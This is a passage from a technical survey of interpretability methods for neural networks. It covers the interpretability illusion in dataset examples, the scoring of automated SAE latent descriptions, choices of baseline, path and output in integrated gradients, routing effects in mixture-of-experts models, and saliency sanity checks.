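| Neuron | 25 | 80% | 6.80 |
| Random direction | 33 | 82% | 6.89 |
| Random draw | 29 | 14% | 5.05 |

Across the four corpora, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average. Nobody had reason to think random directions were meaningful, but their top sentences looked just as coherent as the neurons'. Ten coherent top sentences are therefore weak evidence that a neuron has a particular function.

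Bolukbasi and colleagues tested three compatible explanations. One is that each corpus occupies its own region of BERT's activation space. A linear classifier could identify which corpus a sentence came from with high accuracy, so the sentences furthest along any direction will differ in kind from one corpus to another.

That explains why the pattern changes. The second explanation, for why there is a pattern at all, is that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the top ten sentences in almost any direction include near neighbours. To check this, the researchers compared the distances among the top ten with the distances from each of them to its nearest neighbours. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two sets of distances overlapped by 0.026 on average where annotators had found a pattern and by 0.010 where they had not. Both overlaps are small, but the difference between them is statistically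 significant.

The third explanation is that people see patterns that aren't there. One annotator reported 0.56 patterns per direction and another 1.6. The researchers also checked whether a few odd sentences caused the illusion. The 1% of Quora sentences furthest from the rest filled 48% of all the top-ten places, but the illusion persisted without them, and even without the furthest 10%.

Some neurons' activations do vary with the same property in every corpus. Bolukbasi and colleagues split the sentences in each corpus into fifths by a neuron's activation and counted how often common words appeared in each fifth. For 1.9% of neuron-word pairs, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the fifths in all four corpora. Chance alone would produce a steady change in a single corpus for about 1.7% of pairs, and in all four for far fewer. The words were mostly ones like "can", "is" and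 "that", which a person reading a neuron's top ten sentences would hardly notice.

Their advice is to repeat the search on several corpora before trusting a label.

### Whether images escape the illusion

Bolukbasi and colleagues suggested looking for the same illusion in images. Colin and colleagues came close to doing so. They collected more than 15,000 responses on SAE latents from six vision transformers and analysed the 13,400 from the 377 participants who passed quality checks. For each latent, participants saw a synthetic picture made with MACO, nine photographs that excite the latent, and heat maps of where it responds. Some then clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the latent to respond. Others described the latent in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

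| Model | Location score (chance is 50) | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B, trained on labelled images | 86 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2, trained without labels | 71 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

People were most confident about DINOv2, although it scored lowest of the six models on both location and agreement. So photographs, too, can give people a convincing impression that others don't share and that fails on a new image. But Colin and colleagues did not repeat the study with a second collection of photographs, so they couldn't tell whether a latent's apparent meaning would change with the dataset, as neuron 221's did.

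*From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence that narrow image collections also cause trouble. Two latents can respond to nearly the same photographs, and to the same regions of them, while one encodes whether a pattern is present and the other how dense it is. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra different kinds of evidence about a latent and asked it which of two similar photographs excites the latent more. The table shows GPT-5.6-Terra's accuracy, in per cent, for latents of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. The reconstructions are pictures decoded from the network after the researchers turned the latent up or down.

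| Evidence | Birds | Cars | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written description only | 62.8 | 61.5 | 74.1 |
| Top photographs | 66.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| Top and bottom photographs | 73.0 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| Top and bottom photographs and reconstructions | 74.8 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

With top photographs alone, accuracy was lower on the bird and car datasets than on ImageNet, which covers a thousand classes. Photographs in a narrow collection may share more irrelevant properties, which would explain the difference, but the pairs of birds and cars may also have been harder to tell apart. Adding photographs that barely excite the latent raised accuracy by 6.7 points for birds and 5.8 for cars, but only 2.2 for ImageNet. This improvement also takes the least extra computation, since the same pass over the dataset finds both the photographs that excite the latent most and those that barely excite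 it.

The ambiguity behind the BERT illusion therefore also exists in images. No one has yet tested how much an image unit's label depends on the choice of dataset.

### What is harder about passages

Each activation in a language model occurs at one token, but its cause may be far from that token. A unit could be active on a comma because of a name 200 tokens earlier. A window with 32 tokens of context would cut off the name, so a description of the unit based on that window would probably be about commas.

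Investigators also have to decide whether to look at the token or the whole passage, and recent studies take opposite approaches. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses a filtering prompt that treats the most active span as the main evidence and excludes descriptions that cover only the topic of the sentence. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) trains latents on whole 128-token passages and uses a prompt that rules out looking for a trigger token. Each approach suits some units, since the benchmark of Graham and colleagues includes latents that respond to a question mark and others that stay active through a whole paragraph of French.

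Topic, language and style are also correlated within a corpus. If most of the French in a corpus comes from parliamentary records, a unit that responds to French could have the same top passages as one that responds to formal speech or to politics, and reading more of them would not show which of the three a unit responds to. A corpus with French novels and English parliamentary debates would separate the three.

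Reading the examples is also slow. Fifty passages of 33 tokens total 1,650 tokens, which take about five minutes to read. At that rate, one person would need more than 1,300 hours to read the examples for the roughly 16,000 latents in a typical SAE for one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Most projects therefore have a language model write the descriptions.

### Scoring automated descriptions

A good description should let someone predict when the unit is active. There are four common ways to test this, all of which use a language model as the judge or writer:

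- **Simulation:** the model reads the description and predicts the activation at every token. The score is the correlation with the true activations.
- **Detection:** the model reads a passage and judges whether the latent is active anywhere in it.
- **Fuzzing:** the passage has some tokens marked, and the model judges whether those tokens fit the description.
- **Generation:** the model writes new text from the description, and the score depends on whether this text activates the latent.

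*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a stricter variant of fuzzing. The judge has to identify which activation band each document came from, so a description that fits only the strongest examples scores lower.

A high score doesn't always mean the description is good. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests on Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts SAE latents with their descriptions. For 500 latents of GPT-2 small, the site had cut the active examples to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, which put the peak on the middle token in 91.3% of those examples. Chen tested a rule that ignores the description and the text and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked. The rule's balanced accuracy was 0.979, where chance is 0.5, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the descriptions.

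Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens it marked, so Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the software. With randomly placed marks in the inactive examples, the rule still reached 0.880. The language models didn't appear to use this rule, since they rarely followed it in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer. But a judge could still do well on the test by noticing where the marks are, without understanding the description.

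To fix this, Chen cuts the windows at random positions and repeats the test with descriptions shuffled between latents. On these windows, one judge's simulated activations correlated with the true ones at 0.331 when it was given the right description and at 0.013 when it was given a shuffled one, so the descriptions do contain information about the latents.

### Where the descriptions fail

Some descriptions are too broad because the test text contains too few near misses. Schulz and Fallows (2025), in *Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent*, showed this with an artificial feature active only on mammals. They used gradient descent to find the one-token label from which a language model could best predict the feature. In text that mentioned few other animals, the search settled on "animal", because that label was almost never wrong. When they added more mentions of birds,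 frogs and other non-mammals, it settled on "mamm".

A description can also be accurate and still fit many latents. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, analysed 722 latents from two language models that experts had labelled by hand. Of these, 82.1% shared their label with at least one other latent, and 101 were labelled "plural nouns". The experts noted differences among these 101, with some responding in algebra and others in scientific writing or in several languages. McCann proposes testing whether a description can be used to distinguish the passages that activate a latent from those that activate its most similar neighbours. "Plural nouns" would score about 0.5, or chance, against a neighbour that also responds to plural nouns. McCann expects automated labels to be shared even more often, but did not test any.

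A more recent result resembles the one for random directions in BERT. McCann reports that Heap and colleagues found that SAEs get similar interpretability scores whether the language model they are trained on has random weights or learned ones.

Other descriptions are misleading. In the benchmark of Graham and colleagues, the description of a latent for the number "1" led GPT-4o to miss the pattern, even though GPT-4o had also seen the strongest corpus examples. When only reasonably fluent texts were counted, GPT-4o's attempts beat the strongest corpus examples on just 17.3% of latents. Some of this may be due to GPT-4o's writing rather than the descriptions, but the description of the "1" latent would also have misled a person who relied on it.

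*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case in Gemma 2 9B. Neuronpedia describes one latent as responding to coding syntax and web development, but a sentence about HTML written from that description gave an activation of 0. The paper's description named the programming language Dart, and a sentence written from it reached 135.54, well above the highest activation listed for the latent, 80.589. Text about Dart does fit "coding syntax", which may be why the broader description seemed plausible.

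He and colleagues also compared descriptions from several models by generation, in two layers of Gemma 2 9B:

| Source of the description | First layer tested | Second layer tested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neuronpedia's default, by GPT-4o-mini | 21.0% | 27.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0% | 49.4% |
| GPT-5 | 38.9% | 49.3% |
| SAEExplainer | 46.1% | 54.5% |

A stronger model nearly doubles the score, so the weaker model's writing was part of the problem. SAEExplainer's lead is less surprising because He and colleagues trained it toward descriptions whose generated text activates the latent, which is close to what this test measures. Even so, about half of its attempts failed.

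Counterexamples test a proposed description more directly. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), a language model writes counterexamples for a supposed reasoning latent. Some are texts that contain no reasoning but should activate the latent, and others are paraphrases of reasoning that should not activate it. The study then runs both through the model that contains the latent and measures the activations.

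### What each step costs

All units share the corpus pass, but every later step costs something for each unit. The table gives rough totals for one layer with 16,000 latents, assuming one run at a time:

| Step | One latent | 16,000 latents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corpus pass | Shared by all | One pass |
| Person reads 50 short passages | 5 minutes | 1,300 hours |
| Model judges 150 passages | 150 short calls | 2.4 million short calls |
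| EPO search from three starting texts | 8 minutes | 88 days |
| AI agent investigates the latent | 10 to 15 minutes | 111 to 167 days |

The last row uses the running time from *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), whose agent proposes several descriptions of a latent and tests them against one another. Running searches and agents in parallel reduces the waiting time without lowering the total cost.

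It therefore makes sense to collect corpus examples for every latent and reserve prompt search for latents that matter most or whose descriptions fail on new text. SAEExplainer generates a description from a latent's direction in activation space, without using any examples. Each new latent needs only one short generation, but He and colleagues first had to train a separate explainer for each language model they studied.

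## Attributing an output to input tokens

Feature visualization and dataset examples describe what a unit responds to in general, while attribution scores the parts of a single input. The standard methods need only gradients, so they run on a language model without modification. But the scores depend on the researcher's choice of baseline, path, way of combining numbers and output to explain, and most of these choices are harder for text than for images.

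### Gradients and integrated gradients

Let $f(x, y) = xy$. At the input (2, 3), the output is 6. The gradient there is (3, 2), because the output rises three times as fast as $x$ and twice as fast as $y$. These numbers measure the effect of small changes and do not add up to the output.

Gradient times input multiplies the gradient for each input by that input's value, which gives 3 × 2 = 6 for $x$ and 2 × 3 = 6 for $y$. The total is 12, twice the output. For a linear function such as $3x + 2y$, the products would add up to the output, but networks are not linear. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) analyses each component of a transformer to find where the total starts to differ from the output.

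Both methods also use the gradient at a single point, and that gradient can be zero even when the input matters. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no credit, even though the output would be 0 if $x$ were 0.

Their method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$, and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

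$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the flat example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives $x$ the full credit of 1. In general, the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline, which is a property called completeness.

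For $f = xy$ with a baseline of (0, 0), the point a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line is $(2\alpha, 3\alpha)$. The gradient for $x$ is $3\alpha$, which averages 1.5, and the distance is 2, so $x$ scores 3. The gradient for $y$ is $2\alpha$, which averages 1, and the distance is 3, so $y$ also scores 3.

With a baseline of (1, 0), the points are $(1 + \alpha, 3\alpha)$, so $x$ scores 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 and $y$ scores 1.5 × 3 = 4.5. The output is 0 at both baselines and both pairs of scores sum to 6, so we can't use completeness to choose between the baselines.

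A program approximates the integral with a sum over discrete steps. With 20 steps, each using the gradient at its far end, each variable in the first example gets 3.15, which makes the total 5% too high. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, although their translation system needed 100 to 1,000. They advise users to check the total and add steps if it is off.

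### What stands for no input

An object classifier's score for a black image is close to zero, as it should be for a baseline. A black image is still imperfect, because the formula multiplies by each pixel's distance from the baseline, so a black pixel receives zero attribution even when it is part of a crow. Sundararajan and colleagues note that an image of pure noise also represents the absence of objects. Image researchers therefore also have to choose a baseline, but all their candidates are images.

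The all-zero embedding does not correspond to any text, and the alternative baselines also have problems. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) compares four baselines on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT: zeros, the mask token, the padding token and the average of all embeddings. It keeps special tokens, such as the markers for the start and end of a text, at their real values in the baseline, so their scores are always zero.

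Padding tokens lengthen short texts so that every text in a batch has the same length. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, argues that training never adjusts the padding embedding, so it may happen to lie close to some words and far from others. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, suspect that training does change it. Both papers conclude that the mask token is the better choice, since BERT-like models learn to treat it as a gap that any word might fill.

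Sinha Roy and Kundu also measured the model's output when the whole input consists of baseline tokens. It should be close to zero:

| Baseline | 1 token | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mask token | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Padding token | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

Mask tokens are nearly neutral in long inputs but not in short ones, and padding tokens are not neutral at any length.

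The choice can decide whether the method works. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted a special token in part of the training data so that its presence determined the label. They confirmed that the model relied on it, then counted how often each method gave it the highest score. These are the results for integrated gradients on BERT:

| Baseline | Short review sentences | Full film reviews | Wikipedia comments |
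| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero embedding | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Padding token | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Mask token | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.69 |

Padding is the best baseline on one dataset and the worst on the other two. The mask token is the most reliable baseline, but attribution with it still misses the planted token in about 3 of 10 cases on two of the datasets. One reason may be that mask tokens appear in BERT's pretraining but not in its fine-tuning as a classifier. Bastings and colleagues suggest this as the reason the mask token did worse than the unknown-word token in another attribution method.

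Most chatbots predict the next token and have no mask token. Sinha Roy and Kundu suggest using zeros or padding for such models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that these are out of distribution, because the model never learned to treat them as missing information. That paper uses a diffusion language model, which writes by filling in masked positions. The model saw masked words throughout training, so the mask is a natural baseline. The difficulty of choosing a baseline therefore comes partly from how a model is trained, not only from its discrete input.

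Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, do without a baseline. They compare the probability of the response $r$ given the whole prompt $p$ with its average probability over every token $t$ that could stand at position $\mu$:

$$A_\mu = \log \frac{P(r \mid p)}{\sum_t P(t \mid \text{rest of } p)\; P(r \mid p \text{ with } t \text{ at } \mu)}$$

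Every term in the sum refers to a real sequence of tokens, so the method never needs an embedding that lies between words. The full sum takes a lot of compute because it requires running the model on every possible one-token swap. The evidence so far is also limited to seven prompts on eight models.

The formula also caps the score. If the rest of the prompt makes a token 95% certain, the denominator is at least 95% of the numerator, and the score cannot exceed about 0.05. The "of" in "the capital of France" would score almost nothing even if the model's computation depended on it. The method measures what a token adds to its context, which is reasonable to measure but differs from what the network used.

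### The path between embeddings

Integrated gradients follows a straight line, but other paths also give complete scores. For $f = xy$, moving from (0, 0) to (2, 3) by changing $x$ first gives scores of (0, 6), and changing $y$ first gives (6, 0). Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two inputs that play the same role in the function and have the same values.

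Integrated gradients uses gradients along a straight line from a baseline to the input. When the input is a photograph and the baseline is black, the points along the line are darker versions of the photograph, but the line from a baseline embedding to the embedding of "good" passes through points that match no word. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, argue that gradients at these points are unreliable because the model learned only from real embeddings.

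Their method bends the path so that its points lie closer to real words. Starting at the word, it picks a neighbouring word as an anchor, adjusts the anchor slightly, uses the adjusted point as a step on the path and repeats from the anchor. The adjustment makes every number in the vector move steadily from its value in the word to its value in the baseline, as the method's sum requires. But the adjustment also moves the points away from real words. In one setting, the average distance to the nearest word fell only from 0.344 to 0.227.

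Sanyal and Ren tested BERT and two related models on three sets of film reviews. They masked the 20% of words with the highest scores and measured how far the log-probability of the predicted label fell. Their method did better than integrated gradients in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. The size of the fall correlated only weakly (0.32) with how close the path came to real words, and the correlation ranged from 1.00 to −0.68 across the combinations.

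A control experiment also suggests that choosing anchors carefully adds little. On the longest reviews, one model's score improved from −0.446 with a straight line to −0.878 with the best version, but anchors drawn at random from the whole vocabulary gave −0.834. Adding steps makes the scores more complete on a straight line but not on a path through anchors, because each new anchor lengthens the path. Inserting midpoints between existing steps does help, however, and three rounds cut the error from 4.9% to 1.9%.

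Enguehard objects that integrated gradients moves all the words at once. Halfway along the path, every word's embedding is halfway between its baseline and its real value, so the sentence's meaning may have changed completely. Sequential integrated gradients instead moves one word at a time from the mask token to its real embedding and keeps the others fixed.

This means completeness no longer holds for the sentence as a whole. In the toy example, moving $x$ from 0 to 2 while $y$ stays at 3 gives 6, and moving $y$ from 0 to 3 while $x$ stays at 2 also gives 6. The total of 12 is twice the change in the output. On BERT, the total differed from the change in output by 4.82 on average, compared with 0.304 for ordinary integrated gradients.

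Completeness still holds for each word separately, so a word's scores add up to the change in output when the mask token replaces that word alone. If the scores were computed exactly, the method would therefore rank words in the same order as masking them one at a time. This weakens the case for using gradients here, because masking takes one run per word and needs no path.

The method is also slow because it needs a separate path for every word. Scoring 2,000 long reviews for BERT took about five days on one GPU. On short sentences, however, ten steps per word are enough to beat ordinary integrated gradients with 250 steps.

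The results of both studies for DistilBERT on short review sentences allow a rough comparison of path and baseline. More negative numbers are better:

| Method | Padding baseline (Sanyal and Ren) | Mask baseline (Enguehard) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient times input (no baseline) | −0.402 | −0.412 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.950 | −1.96 |
| Discretized integrated gradients | −1.222 | −1.69 |
| Sequential integrated gradients | not tested | −2.02 |

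The two experiments seem comparable for this model, since gradient times input got nearly the same result in both. If so, changing the baseline improves the straight-line path's result by about 1.0, and then changing the path adds at most 0.06. With the mask baseline, the discretized path did worse than the straight line in all nine of Enguehard's combinations. He takes this as evidence that the discreteness of the embedding space is not an important factor.

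Sinha Roy and Kundu tried to repair the discretized path by spacing points evenly along the straight line and choosing an anchor near each. For BERT on long reviews, the median completeness error fell from 110% to 15%. Their method also scored better than both older methods in most tests, but they changed the baseline from padding to the mask token at the same time. Changing the baseline alone can produce gains of this size, so the comparison does not show that the new path helps.

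For models without a mask token, the straight line from baseline to input can badly distort attributions. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) tracked the gradient in LLaMA-3.2 along the line from an all-zero baseline. About 1% of the way along, the gradients were large and concentrated on the first few tokens. The cause is the attention sink, transformers' tendency to attend heavily to the earliest positions regardless of what is there. Further along the line, function words such as "and" often had the largest gradients.

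These gradients all count towards the average. In one example, the model predicted "liberal" and the plain gradient highlighted the word "Columbia", but integrated gradients attributed so much to the opening tokens that "Columbia" no longer stood out. Attention sinks are a feature of transformers, so part of this failure has little to do with words being discrete.

Liu and colleagues compared the methods on six models, using 1,000 passages whose last word depends on distant context. They removed the highest-scoring tokens and measured how far the log-probability of the correct word fell. Integrated gradients did no better than gradient times input on any of the six models, despite needing about 20 times the computation. For Gemma-3 1B, integrated gradients scored 0.69, compared with 1.56 for gradient times input. Results on translations were mixed, and integrated gradients was the best method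 for Gemma-3 4B.

### From a vector to one score

An attribution method produces a score for every number in the input, sometimes thousands per token. These are too many to read separately, so researchers reduce them to one score per token. *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020) lists three common ways to do this: summing the gradient's components, taking its length (the L2 norm), and taking its dot product with the embedding (gradient times input).

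The three scores can disagree. Suppose a token has the embedding (1, 2) and the gradient (3, −2). The sum of the gradient's entries is 1, which suggests that the token mildly supports the output. The gradient's length is about 3.6, so the token appears to matter a great deal, but a length can't show whether it supports or opposes the output. The dot product of the embedding and the gradient is 3 − 4 = −1, which suggests that the token opposes the output.

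Image researchers face the same choice. They usually add up a pixel's three colour values. *There and Back Again* (2020) compares sums, maxima and norms for saliency maps from deeper layers, where each location has a long vector. However, a bad reduction is easier to notice in a picture because people can often see whether the map follows the object.

Bastings and colleagues show how much depends on this step. In one review sentence, the name "eastwood" had the highest score of all tokens by gradient length and the lowest by gradient times input. To find out which reduction to trust, they planted a pair of tokens whose order determined the label, and measured what share of the top two places went to the pair. These are the results for short review sentences, on BERT and on an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word:

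| Reduction of the gradient | BERT | LSTM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Mean | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Dot product with the embedding | 0.31 | 0.92 |

The best reduction for one network is poor for the other. Discrete input cannot explain this difference, because both networks receive the same words. Bastings and colleagues guess that BERT's residual connections, which carry information past each layer unchanged, make its gradients less noisy.

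The reductions also measure different things. Adding up integrated gradients over a token's dimensions preserves completeness, so the token scores still sum to the change in the output. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses this to divide the effect of inserting a prompt exactly among the positions. Vector lengths don't sum to the change in the output, and because they are never negative, they cannot show that a token lowered it. Liu and colleagues prove that, to a first approximation, the length of the gradient gives the largest change in the output that a small shift of the embedding could cause. But that shift can be in any direction, including one with no other token in it.

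### Which output to explain

A language model's output is less clear-cut than a classifier's top label. The model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the token it produces may be only slightly more probable than others that would have worked just as well.

One remedy is to ask why the model chose one token over a particular alternative. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) describes Yin and Neubig's (2022) contrastive versions of gradient length and gradient times input, which use the gradient of the difference between two logits, such as those for "has" and "have". A word that raises both logits equally gets no credit, while a singular subject should get a lot.

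Another approach is to explain the whole distribution of predictions. Liu and colleagues measure how strongly each input token could shift that distribution, without choosing a target token. This suits translation, where a phrase may have many good renderings and the gradient for one of them could be misleading. In their tests, the best of their methods beat the best older one in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, although the tests measured the probability of one particular token rather than the whole distribution.

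After choosing the token, one must also choose whether to explain its logit, its log-probability or its probability. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, computed integrated gradients for the same tokens using each of the three, and the rankings of the prompt tokens correlated at only 0.47 to 0.62. A token's log-probability also depends on the logits of all its competitors, so an input that raises every logit equally changes the token's logit but not its log-probability. In a classifier tested on Wikipedia comments, Bastings and colleagues found that replacing the logit with the probability reduced the success rate of the mask baseline from 0.69 to 0.27.

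### The Attribution Contract

Generation adds a difficulty that classifiers do not have. Each token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so the model's own words can receive attribution alongside the user's. Nguyen proposes that every attribution should come with a contract that specifies five things, whose initials spell SCOPE:

| Element | What it specifies | Options in the example below |
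| --- | --- | --- |
| Score | The number to explain | Log-probability, logit or probability |
| Conditioning | What stays at its real value | Nothing, or the words already written |
| Output | The text to explain | "noir", or the whole sentence |
| Process | How the model generates | One token at a time, from left to right |
| Eligible features | What can receive a score | The prompt, with or without the words already written |

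In the example, a user asks for a French translation of "The dog is black." and the model writes "Le chien est noir." If both the prompt and the earlier output can receive attribution, most of the attribution for "noir" goes to "Le chien est", because these words make an adjective likely. If the earlier output is held fixed and only the prompt can receive attribution, the attribution concentrates on "black". Both results are correct, but the first measures the influence of all the preceding text, while the second measures only the influence of the prompt.

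A third approach explains the whole French sentence in terms of the prompt. Its score is the sum of the output tokens' log-probabilities, so a single attribution can cover a long answer, but it no longer shows which part of the prompt led to which word.

Nguyen measured how much the choice matters on 120 factual questions. He used OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model, with integrated gradients from a zero baseline and answers of up to 16 tokens. With everything eligible, the absolute attribution divided as follows:

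| Part of the input | Share |
| --- | --- |
| The model's own earlier tokens | 29% |
| The question | 25% |
| The system prompt | 10% |
| Formatting tokens of the chat template | 36% |

Much of the last share went to the start-of-text token, which acts as an attention sink. Liu and colleagues found that the path from a zero baseline exaggerates the earliest positions, so the exact percentages would probably change with a different baseline. The percentages also come from short answers, and a model writing a long answer has many more of its own tokens to draw on.

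Nguyen then held the model's earlier tokens fixed by setting their baseline equal to their real embeddings. These tokens don't move along the path, so they score exactly zero. Fixing them also changed how the prompt tokens ranked. The new ranking correlated with the old one at 0.63, and on average only 56% of the top five tokens stayed the same.

The self-attribution fallacy is the mistake of treating an explanation of why the model chose the next token as if it showed which part of the input led to the output. Suppose a model summarises a document and adds a false detail. An attribution for the false word may fall mostly on the preceding words of the summary, which suggests that the document had nothing to do with the error. But the attribution only explains the choice of that one token. To find out which passage misled the model, an investigator has to hold the summary fixed and score the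 document.

The second contract measures what the prompt contributes given the words the model has already written, but leaves out the prompt's role in producing those words. For example, "the dog" may get little credit for "noir", even though it is the reason the sentence begins with "Le chien".

Some questions require attributing an output to tokens the model wrote rather than to its prompt. *Is Reasoning Always Useful?* (2026) holds the prompt and images fixed and scores only the model's reasoning tokens to see how they affect a search result. Such questions would arise for any model that reads its own output, whether or not its tokens are discrete.

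### Why expert routing breaks completeness

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. In each expert layer, a router scores a set of small networks, called experts, and sends each token to the few with the highest scores. The layer then combines their outputs using weights that depend on the same scores. These weights change smoothly with the input, but the set of selected experts changes abruptly.

A one-variable example shows why this matters. Suppose expert A computes $x$ for inputs below 0.5, and expert B computes $x + 1$ for the rest. Between a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, the output rises from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on both sides of the switch, so integrated gradients gives $x$ a score of 1. The missing 1 comes from the jump at 0.5, which the gradients don't capture. Adding steps can't recover it, because completeness requires a function without jumps.

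Nguyen tested the effect on 60 questions by computing the attributions in two ways. In one, the router chose experts afresh at every step of the path. In the other, it kept the experts it had chosen for the real input. The table shows the median completeness error as a percentage of the change in output:

| Steps | Experts chosen afresh | Experts held fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 121% | 37% |
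| 200 | 47% | 17% |

When experts were chosen afresh, the error rose and fell as the number of steps increased, and it was lower at 20 steps (56%) than at 50. When the experts were fixed, the error fell steadily, and at 200 steps it was smaller than with fresh choices for 57 of the 60 questions. Two other mixture-of-experts models behaved similarly. A programming mistake is an unlikely cause, since the same code was accurate to within 0.001% on a linear model.

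Fixing the experts slightly changes what the attribution explains. In the one-variable example, using expert B throughout gives an output of 1 at the baseline, so the difference to explain is 1 and the score of 1 accounts for all of it. However, the attribution no longer covers the router's choice of B, which may be the input's most important effect.

Nguyen also tested a diffusion language model whose discrete choices stay fixed along the path. Its error generally fell with more steps, but was still 13% after 2,048. Sundararajan and colleagues reached 5% with at most 300 steps on most of their networks. The diffusion model differs from OLMoE in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence about routing than the comparison within OLMoE. The jumps come from a discrete choice inside the network, so an image model with routed experts should have them too.

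Incomplete scores can still rank tokens usefully. When Nguyen deleted the top-scoring tokens from OLMoE's input, the fresh-routing ranking beat random orderings for 91% of the targets, and the size of the completeness error correlated only weakly with how well a ranking did (−0.26).

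## Testing whether an attribution is faithful

Nobody knows the correct attribution for a real prediction, so researchers have to test attribution methods indirectly. They can destroy what the network has learned and see whether the attribution scores change, train a network to rely on a cue they planted, or remove parts of the input and measure the effect. Moving from images to text changes the removal test the most.

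### Randomising the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two checks for image networks. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the attribution after each layer. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled image labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. An attribution that reflects what the original network learned should change substantially in both cases.

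Plain gradient maps changed when the network's layers were randomized, and so did maps from GradCAM, which uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map even after every layer was randomized. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM and guided backpropagation maps together, also failed the test.

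When Adebayo and colleagues tested integrated gradients and gradient times input, keeping the signs of the scores made the rank correlation with the original map fall to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. When they ignored the signs, the maps stayed similar, and a viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph. Both methods multiply a gradient by the input or by its distance from a baseline, so the image stays visible in the map whatever the gradient is.

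Some of the maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. Adebayo and colleagues explain the resemblance with a one-layer convolutional network, in which the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the filter's neighbouring positions are active. The pattern of active positions is the same throughout a uniform region and changes at an edge. People expect the outline of a bird to matter, so a map that traces outlines looks right to them even if it has nothing to do with what the network learned.

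Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the results of these checks depend on the task. In images of handwritten digits, the digit is the only object, so a good map for a trained network and a map for a random one may both highlight it. They designed two kinds of task to avoid this problem. In one, they erased the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell which images were incomplete. In the other, they paired two photographs, only one of which determined the label. On these tasks, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks, and in the paired images it highlighted the photograph that determined the label.

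This means guided backpropagation doesn't always ignore the model. On the original tasks, though, a user still couldn't tell from its map whether the network had been trained. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) adds that randomising the upper layers leaves some statistics of the activations nearly unchanged, so a low-noise attribution should stay somewhat similar to the one produced before randomisation. A method can also score better on the check just because it is noisier.

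Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, repeated the checks on a BERT model that classifies short review sentences. They ran integrated gradients with and without the final multiplication by the distance from the baseline. On images, maps made with the multiplication kept about twice as much structural similarity to the originals as maps made without it. On BERT, both versions changed immediately, and their median cosine similarity to the original scores was close to zero. Kokhlikyan and colleagues attribute the difference to the lack of a strong spatial pattern in embedding dimensions and to positive and negative scores cancelling when summed over each token.

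Images and text differ less than this suggests, because cosine similarity takes signs into account. The image scores also fell close to zero on rank correlation, another signed measure, once the first layer was randomized. The main difference is that text has no outline that could remain after the signs are lost.

A textual counterpart of the edge detector would mark the words readers expect to matter, whatever the model does. A fixed list of sentiment words would highlight "gorgeous" in a film review even for a model that judged reviews only by their length. The list would fail a randomisation check because its scores never change, but many readers would accept its highlights.

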